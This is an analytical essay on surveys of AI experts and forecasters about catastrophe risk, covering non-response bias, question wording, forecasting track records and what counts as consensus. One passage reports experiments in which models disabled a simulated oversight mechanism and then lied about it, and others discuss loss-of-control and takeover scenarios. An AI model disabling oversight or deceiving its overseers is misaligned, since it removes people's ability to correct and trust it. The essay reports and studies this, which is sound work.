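AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, and critics suspected that this influenced the questions. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents in order to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that somebody biased the results, but it doesn't address how funders can influence a field by paying for some questions and not others. A team with different backers might, for example, have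 asked thousands of published AI researchers about autonomous weapons.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task. The question about good and bad long-run outcomes does require that assumption, but the questions directly about extinction don't, and their median answers were 5% or 10%. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

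Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey but regretted it because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a related complaint in 2026, telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. In her reply, Grace largely concedes van Erven's point. She lists as a weakness that the survey doesn't show which extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind, and adds that many may have been thinking of something other than literal extinction. This is the criticism that matters most for the claim about two scenarios, because the 5% covers every route to extinction.

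Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, a criticism the FAQ doesn't answer. She also guessed that busy senior people would be less likely to reply, and the survey's data support her. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as authors in general. But 59% of those who did respond gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, nearly the same as the 58% of all respondents. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, the figure was 48%.

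### Whether worried people answered more often

The criticism that Grace discusses at greatest length is that people who fear AI were more likely to answer. Her reply has several parts.

- A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey this large. In one analysis of 199 surveys, the median was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%.
- The vague invitation gave most people little reason to expect questions about extinction, and the payment gave people of any opinion a reason to answer.
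- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few left in protest halfway through.
- Among people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or similar was also 5%.

The completion rate settles the question of people dropping out, but it doesn't count people like Dietterich, who look at a survey and never start. In 2023, 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, answered nothing. If they had all answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 49%, and the median would have dropped just below 5%. Many of the 492 were probably just busy, so their absence can't have made much difference.

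The last item is Grace's best evidence. Someone who has barely thought about a danger is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to warn people about it, so it is very hard to argue that activists produced the 5% median. But the same people have the least basis for an estimate. If someone who can't remember ever thinking about the subject answers 5%, they may just mean that they think it's unlikely but don't really know.

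### How far non-response could move the median

Activists are not the only possible source of non-response bias. A mild difference between a large number of people can be enough. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, who would give one of three answers:

| Answer | Researchers | Response rate | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 520 | 12.5% | 65 |
| 5% | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| 20% | 280 | 19.6% | 55 |
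| Total | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |

More than half of the researchers would answer 1%, so the true median is 1%. Only 65 of the 150 respondents give that answer, so the survey's median is 5%. The most worried researchers are about 1.6 times as likely to respond as the least worried, and most people in every group ignore the invitation. If the least worried were the most likely to respond, the bias would go in the other direction.

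In the real 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The response rate was 15%, so if only 48% of non-respondents would have done the same, the figure for everyone would be 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48%, or 49.5%, and the true median would be slightly below 5%. A gap of ten percentage points between the two groups is quite possible.

People who refuse to answer on principle would matter less. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks this is unlikely. Even if all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, about 53% of all the researchers would still give at least 5%.

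The survey can't establish that the true median is 5% rather than, for example, 3%. The bias would have to be much larger to produce this result if almost nobody in the population saw a serious risk. AI Impacts suggests narrowing the range by paying some people much more than $50 and measuring how the answers change. In Müller and Bostrom's older survey, three late replies gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but the comparison covered only predicted dates, not views on the danger.

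### Who is missing

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded to the 2023 survey and 589 who hadn't. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so the average probability of disaster might have been lower if more of them had responded, but only slightly, because they made up about a tenth of the people invited. In the Delphi study, 68% of the experts were men.

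People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Their missing answers would probably have raised the estimate, since researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, twice the median for those who studied in Europe or North America. Very few respondents came from the rest of the world. The published regional breakdown of answers on when AI will outperform humans at every task covers 1,609 people, and only 72 of them had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America.

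Industry researchers were also underrepresented, and were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This probably mattered little here, because industry and academia had the same median of 5%.

For the institute's first scenario, the surveys' most important gap is their shortage of specialists on weapons and armed conflict. The ESPAI invites only published AI researchers, and LEAP has no separate group for experts on war. In the Delphi study, a computer security specialist with no knowledge of armies could rate weapons and cyberattacks. The XPT did recruit nuclear experts, but its published median for extinction combines their answers with biologists' answers.

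Specialists in conflict would know things that AI researchers usually don't, such as how commanders behave when they lose contact with a weapon, how often false alarms have nearly started wars, and what usually stops a crisis from escalating. They might give a disaster with autonomous weapons a higher or lower probability than AI researchers do, but no large survey has included enough of them to show which.

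## How far wording and track record limit the estimates

Even a well-chosen group of experts may give different estimates if researchers word the question differently. The ESPAI tested this by giving each respondent one of three versions of its question about human extinction, chosen at random.

### Three versions of one question

All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this. The control version asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. The hundred-year version was the same as the general one but added a deadline of 100 years. Grace and colleagues got these answers in 2023:

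| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median for the control version was twice as high as for the general version, though it should not have been higher at all. The general version covers any human extinction caused by AI advances, which includes extinction because people can't control an AI. It also covers other cases, such as a war fought with AI weapons that obey their orders.

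Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Respondents were assigned at random, so the groups should have held much the same views. The gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be due to chance, but the 2022 survey produced the same medians of 5% and 10% with about 150 people per version. Wording is therefore a more likely cause of the difference than chance.

The medians make the effect look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people giving at least 10% rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. The mean for the control version was only about a fifth higher than for the general one.

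One possible explanation is that a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists call judging a detailed story more probable than a general statement that includes it the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have read the question about loss of control as asking what would happen if humans had already lost control. Someone who sees a 50% chance of losing control, and a 10% chance of extinction if that happens, could consistently answer 10% to that reading and 5% to the general question.

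Either way, the answers can't show how much of the danger comes from deliberate harm. The risk from all AI advances minus the risk from uncontrollable AI should equal the risk from wars, terrorism and everything else, but these medians give minus 5 percentage points.

The hundred-year version doesn't have this problem, because its figures are equal to or lower than the general version's. The equal medians could mean that researchers expect most of the danger within a century, or that many paid little attention to the deadline.

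Nearly everyone also answered the older question about five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and the question assumes that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, so its figures should normally be higher than those for extinction alone. The median was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, a little over half the mean for the general version. Having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes may have lowered people's answers. In the Delphi study, dividing points among five levels of harm may have raised them, so it is hard to predict whether a format will raise or lower estimates.

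AI Impacts notes that all four questions produced medians of 5% or 10%, and concludes that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, however the question is worded. That is fair as a rough estimate of the risk these respondents see. But comparing two routes to disaster requires more precision, because rewording a question can change the answers as much as asking about a different route.

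### A difference of nearly a million times

Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the ESPAI. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take before this had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being possible. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, compared with 17 years for the second group.

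Some changes to a question don't affect the answers. When the organisers asked how much priority society should give to AI safety research, they showed half of the respondents an extra example about biased AI systems, and the answers stayed the same.

The most extreme result comes from a survey of college graduates without special expertise, also run by the XPT's organisers. Some respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered the usual question. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between, for example, 5% and 1 in 20 million.

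This experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it doesn't show which change mattered. It also doesn't show which estimate was better. The usual question may lead people to think only of whole percentages, while the lightning example may suggest that a sensible answer has many zeros.

Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect is possible among AI researchers but think quantitative training may protect them. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0% or 1%. She adds that if 5% meant something tiny, it would be unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant, and that the effect has turned up only once, as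 far as she knows.

The point about whole numbers is good, but it depends on people having a definite figure in mind before they read the question. Someone who has barely thought about the subject may only feel that extinction is unlikely, and might write 5% on one form and 1 in a million on another. The organisers could test this by giving the lightning version to a random group of AI researchers. Until somebody does, the ESPAI medians are better evidence that researchers take the risk seriously than of how large it is.

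### What a longer or shorter list does

A questionnaire's list of scenarios can change the ranking even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose an expert thinks that if AI causes a catastrophe, there is a 40% chance that deliberate harm is the cause, a 35% chance that it is misaligned AI, and a 25% chance that it is an accident. The expert then fills in three questionnaires:

| List of options | Deliberate harm | Misaligned AI | Accident | Ranked first |
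|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40% | 35% | 25% | Deliberate harm |
| Deliberate harm split into cyber, biological and military | 16%, 14% and 10% | 35% | 25% | Misaligned AI |
| No accidents | 53% | 47% | – | Deliberate harm, with a majority |

The last row assumes that the expert shares out the missing 25% in proportion to the other two.

Respondents who know little about the subject may instead spread their points evenly across the options. Deliberate harm would then get 33% as one of three options, but 60% in total if it were split to make up three of five. Splitting a scenario can therefore lower the rank of each part while raising their combined total.

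Real surveys show signs of both problems. In the ESPAI, respondents could add a scenario of their own, and 75% of the 115 who did thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. That is about as high as the figure for engineered viruses, but these people chose their own topics, and nobody knows how the other 1,230 respondents would have rated those scenarios.

Asking about particular cases first can also affect how people answer a broader question. ESPAI respondents estimated that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Before the question about occupations, respondents had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have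 made full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause of the gap, which has appeared in every round since 2016.

Researchers could test the claim that experts rank deliberate harm and misalignment highest by giving random groups of experts different lists of scenarios. If these two came out on top with five options, with ten options and with a blank box, the ranking would probably reflect what the experts believe.

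### Calibration and the Brier score

An estimate that stays the same when the question is reworded can still be wrong, so how well the same people have predicted other things also matters. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. One forecaster says 50% every day. Another says 80% on five days, four of which turn out wet, and 20% on the other five, one of which turns out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps you decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 every day, while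 the second scores 0.04 on eight days and 0.64 on two, an average of 0.16.

People have long doubted whether a unique event can have a probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) mentions John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics. The usual reply is that every event is unique in some way. No two elections are the same, but a person who forecasts fifty of them builds a record that others can check.

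Forecasting track records are often good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms, in which events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. In some highly consequential areas, however, the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found similar errors on Kalshi and Polymarket, two sites where people bet on future events. Prices for political events were often too close to 50%, and the size of the error depended on the subject and how far off the event was. A good record of forecasting elections a month ahead is therefore limited evidence that forecasts of AI disasters in 2050 are accurate.

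### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given in 2022 to what actually happened:

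| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, because the experts did worse on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

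Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a point in favour of surveys. Even so, the median didn't clearly beat predicting that current trends would continue.

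LEAP began only in 2025, and there seems to be no comparable scoring of its groups yet, but one question from spring 2026 gives an early indication. Members predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for December, and a further rise of 10% to 13% would pass the other two.

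Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In a survey about 2025, their forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That survey looked only one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting three years ahead, as in the XPT.

Still, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post, notes that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. AI has since solved one. Some experts reply that these failures amount to a single mistake, because progress on one test usually comes with progress on the others, so someone who underestimated AI in 2022 would have been wrong about all of them. They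 add that even a good forecaster makes some mistakes. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from how often something has happened before works badly for AI, where arguments about the effect of more computing power have done better.

### Does that make them bad judges of harm?

Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities can underestimate harm as a result. In the 2025 study of epidemics, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of virologists on a test. Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures but sees only a 10% chance that AI will reach that level in time. Their estimate is then 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or 0.42%. If AI is in fact certain to reach that level, the estimate should be 1.5%, more than three times as high.

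But those forecasters also made the opposite mistake, overestimating how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. Harm depends on what AI can do, how people use it, how well defences work and whether anybody wants to attack, so a forecaster can be too pessimistic about one of these and too optimistic about another.

The XPT offers a partial test of whether good short-term forecasters see long-term risks more clearly. If they do, the most accurate participants should have leaned towards higher or lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and risk estimates. But most of the 38 questions used to measure accuracy weren't about tests of AI, so this doesn't rule out that people who predict AI progress well also judge AI risk well.

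AI experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, but the hydrogen forecasts are a reason for caution about trusting the experts' 3% estimate for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, and on hydrogen they were further from the truth. People who generally expect rapid change will do well whenever change is rapid, whether or not they understand the dangers.

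If forecasters still underestimate AI progress, their estimates for loss of control probably need a bigger correction than their estimates for autonomous weapons. A takeover by misaligned AI would require systems far beyond today's, so estimates of its probability before 2050 depend heavily on the expected speed of progress. Estimates for autonomous weapons depend less on it, because armies could cause a disaster with drones that already exist.

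Using AI forecasters instead of people wouldn't solve the problem yet. AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but according to Astral Codex Ten, they have also underestimated AI progress. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that when these systems are told to assume fast progress, they raise their estimates for every AI question without working out what the assumption implies.

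### Why years without a catastrophe settle so little

The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If a sceptic put the chance at 1%, five years without such a catastrophe would do little to show which estimate was better.

1. If the sceptic is right, the chance of five quiet years was 99%.
2. If the Delphi experts are right, it was 78.5%.
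3. The quiet years therefore favour the sceptic by 99 to 78.5, or about 1.26 to 1.

Someone who gave each side an even chance at the start should now give the sceptic about a 56% chance of being right. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the sceptic's favour would take thirteen independent five-year periods without a catastrophe, or 65 years. A catastrophe would shift the odds towards the Delphi experts by a factor of 21.5.

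Brier scores, where lower is better, can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. After five years without a catastrophe, the sceptic scores 0.0001 and the experts score 0.046, more than 400 times as much. But even if the true risk is 21.5%, the sceptic will get the better score 78.5% of the time. Brier scores are fair on average over many questions, but there are few catastrophes to ask about.

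Smaller probabilities are even harder to tell apart. A century without extinction would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1. (If humanity did die out, nobody would be left to compare the scores.)

The ranking of routes is even harder to check. One expert might put weapons at 21% and misalignment at 17%, and another might reverse the two figures. If neither catastrophe happens, both experts get the same total score.

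Questions about events short of catastrophe can help judge between forecasters who disagree about the danger, if they also answer these questions differently. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

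### What the estimates are still good for

AI Impacts gives two reasons to collect such guesses even if they are unreliable. The first is that surveys have shown that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, after others had claimed that none did. The second is that governments have to guess how dangerous a technology is when they decide whether to rush or regulate it, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough and responding with more careful study instead of acting on the exact figures.

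This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify choosing between two scenarios whose estimates differ by only a few percentage points, because the wording may have caused the difference.

Large gaps between answers within one questionnaire are more trustworthy than gaps between studies that ask different questions. In the 2024 ESPAI, nearly twice as many researchers were seriously concerned about false information as about AI with the wrong goals. A different wording might change both figures, but it would have to affect them very unequally to reverse the order. Between studies, even a twofold difference may come from wording alone, since the median answer to the extinction question doubled when it asked about human inability to control AI.

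Changes over time are informative if the wording stays fixed. Between 2022 and 2023, the ESPAI's mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the expected date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. The researchers apparently came to expect faster progress without becoming more afraid of it. The organisers invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest. The median of 10% reported for 2024 can be compared with 2023's 5% only if both come from the same version of the question, because the control version already had a median of 10% in 2022.

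LEAP can track changes in opinion by asking the same people again. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The question and the people were the same, so neither wording nor recruitment can explain the rise. But the scale measures importance, and a technology can be important without being dangerous. Repeating LEAP's 2026 questions about disasters would show whether fear has risen too.

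The written reasons for the forecasts may turn out to be the most useful part of these surveys. LEAP's members had written about 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts by late 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues. A forecast for 2050 can't be scored for decades, but researchers can often test the reason behind it much sooner. For example, if someone considers an AI-assisted epidemic unlikely because a chatbot can't teach laboratory skills, an eight-week trial with beginners can test whether it can.

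## When agreement among experts amounts to a consensus

Journalists and campaigners rarely quote the experts' reasons, or the wording of the question they answered. More often they write that "experts agree", or that some share of experts believes something. Readers may take this to mean a consensus, which exists when nearly everyone competent to judge a specific claim accepts it after a chance to examine the evidence and object. Other kinds of result can look similar:

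| Result | What readers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The answer of the person in the middle | Whether anyone else gave a similar answer |
| Majority | More than half of those who answered accept a claim | Why the rest don't |
| Signed statement | The signatories accept its wording | Why they signed, and how many others declined |
| Negotiated report | Every party can live with the text | What each party would have written alone |

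The best-known negotiated texts come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Government delegates approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This produces wording that nobody strongly objects to, but that may be more cautious than what most of the scientists believe.

### Conditions for trusting agreement

Experts in a field can all agree because they learned the same mistake from the same textbook. Philosophers and social scientists who study expertise therefore consider how many experts agree, whether they judged independently, whether they share good evidence, and whether they have been right before.

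A small calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose 101 experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right.

- If they all judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time.
- If they belong to three schools of thought of roughly equal size, and everyone follows the leader of their school, the majority is right about 65% of the time.
- If they all follow one person, the majority is right 60% of the time.

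The group that follows one person would look like the strongest consensus, because it would always be unanimous.

The claim that human activity is warming the planet meets all these conditions. Well over 90% of the climate papers that take a position accept it. The evidence comes from thermometers, satellites, ocean buoys and ice cores, and separate teams in many countries collect and check it. Climate scientists have also made predictions that could easily have failed. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, and later measurements showed both.

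Climate scientists still disagree about how much warming to expect. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4°C, so the top of the range is 1.6 times the bottom.

Claims about AI risk do much worse on all four conditions. The widest agreement is about priorities. Grace and colleagues report that 70% of researchers in the 2023 ESPAI thought society should prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. But 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. When asked which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower speed than today's and 39% chose a faster one.

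Opinions about the probability of a catastrophe differ far more than the IPCC's range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. (The institute picked these people for their disagreement, so a random group would probably be less divided.)

The experts' opinions may also not be independent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found two clusters of beliefs among 111 experts. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that humans could always turn it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. People can reason from one of these beliefs to another, so the clusters don't prove that experts copied their colleagues.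 But if people do adopt such beliefs as a set, ten experts who agree provide little more evidence than one.

The experts can all read the same evidence, but it is less conclusive than climate measurements. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Experts may disagree about whether this is an early version of a real danger or the result of an artificial instruction. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient to tell whether such behaviour would lead to a loss of control.

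Superforecasters earned their record of accuracy mostly on geopolitical questions, and they have underestimated AI progress. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened on the scale these surveys ask about.

### What the Delphi panel agreed on

Few surveys of AI risk define how much agreement counts as a consensus. The Delphi study of 272 experts did so for two of its topics, who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, both of which experts rated on five-point scales. The researchers called a result a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives 50% instead of 60%.) They thought that requiring 90% of experts to choose the same number would be too strict, but that accepting an even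 split across three numbers would be too lax.

Three invented panels show how the rule works:

| Panel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Within one point of the median (4) | On the median | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 10% | 65% | 20% | 95% | 65% | Yes |
| B | 0% | 5% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 95% | 40% | No |
| C | 5% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 15% | 85% | 65% | No |

For most risks, the experts reached a consensus that AI users and people affected by AI decisions are highly or extremely vulnerable. For most risks, they also agreed that the developers of general-purpose models bear high or primary responsibility.

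Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable" (5), 81% of the results met the consensus rule, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable" (3). The scale explains part of this difference. A median of 5 requires at least half of the answers to be 5, so the rule's condition about answers on the median is already nearly met. A median of 3 doesn't require half of the answers to be 3.

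Some of the agreement may come from experts conforming after they see each other's answers between rounds, although this exchange can also clear up misunderstandings about definitions. Agreement about responsibility also depends partly on shared values. The researchers point out that better data could settle who is exposed to a risk, but not whether a company that supplies computing power should be responsible for harm caused by its customers' AI agents.

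The researchers did not apply the rule to severity, because for that question the experts had spread 100 points over five levels of harm instead of choosing one. They report that the median scores clustered around "substantial", the middle level, while experts differed sharply on the probability of a catastrophe. Experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no precedents, than about risks that do, such as cybercrime. The researchers found "dispersion rather than consensus" on the experts' top concerns.

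### What signatories endorsed

People who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did not endorse a probability, a date, a policy or a particular route to extinction.

Even a small probability of extinction can be a reason to sign. A 1% chance that 8 billion people die means 80 million expected deaths. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and someone who expects it could therefore both sign without compromising their views.

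In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes a ban that would end partly on the basis of a "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence is safe, but it sets no threshold for consensus. If 85% of scientists considered superintelligence safe, this condition would be met under a simple majority threshold but not under a 90% threshold.

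The signature count also includes people who are not AI experts. The Future of Life Institute lists the actor Stephen Fry and the media figure Steve Bannon among the initial signatories, along with Bengio and Hinton. Some people may have signed because they fear a takeover by misaligned AI, and others because they fear mass unemployment or a company with too much power. Neither this statement nor the 2023 one ranks scenarios. The ban would not cover today's autonomous weapons.

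### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at a 2023 summit on AI safety commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments, the chair or any individual contributor, so it would be wrong to cite it as an agreement among 30 governments.

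This independence allowed the writers to describe disagreements openly instead of looking for wording that everyone could accept. They also had senior advisers with very different views, including Hinton and Thomas Dietterich, who criticized the ESPAI's questions.

On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion about the likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider the scenario likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions:

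1. Will AI systems become able to undermine human control?
2. Will they tend to use those abilities in harmful ways?
3. Will people deploy them where they have the opportunity?

Differences on each step multiply. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 60% chance, assuming the previous steps have happened, and another gives each step 20%. Their estimates for each step differ by a factor of three, but the first expert's overall estimate is 21.6%, which is 27 times the second's 0.8%.

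A person could also deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues call misalignment the more common concern, but they don't say how many experts share it.

The evidence on malicious use is firmer. Criminals and groups with links to governments already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and there are many documented cases of AI-assisted scams and blackmail. The main uncertainties are about scale, such as whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds back people who want biological weapons. Experts can agree that people already misuse AI without considering misuse the most likely cause of a catastrophe. The chapter on malicious use has no section on autonomous weapons, because the report covers general-purpose AI.

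Some conclusions in the report by Bengio and colleagues may already be out of date, because it covers only evidence published before December 2025. They judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. At that time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, METR had measured agents reliably completing tasks that take a person more than three hours, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July.

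In July 2026, the United Nations published a second international assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI* quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the 40-member panel, as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". He doesn't rank the two dangers, and saying that science can't rule them out doesn't mean he expects either one.

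These five documents are also less independent than they look, so citing them all as separate confirmations counts some people more than once. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and signed both the 2023 and 2025 statements. At least six members of the report's writing team also co-authored the Delphi study, and many of that study's co-authors took part in it as experts.

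### How survey results change in the retelling

The Future of Life Institute writes that "more than half of AI experts" believe there is a one in ten chance that AI will cause human extinction. In the 2023 ESPAI, the share who gave at least a 10% chance was 38%, 41%, 47% or 51%, depending on the question. Only the question about human inability to control AI produced a share above half. It had 661 respondents, so sampling error alone could have moved the 51% by almost four points either way.

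All four questions also covered outcomes other than extinction. Grace and colleagues write "at least" 10% in some places and "greater than" 10% in others, which matters because many people answer exactly 10%.

The institute may have had another round of the survey in mind. In 2022 the median answer to the control question was 10%, so at least half of its 162 respondents gave 10% or more. The median reported for 2024 is also 10%. The institute could therefore be roughly right about the number, but the researchers were asked about more than extinction.

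Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presents the median answer of 5% as the researchers' shared estimate, although many of them gave much higher or lower figures. The article also describes the 5% as the chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, but the median for the question about control was 10%.

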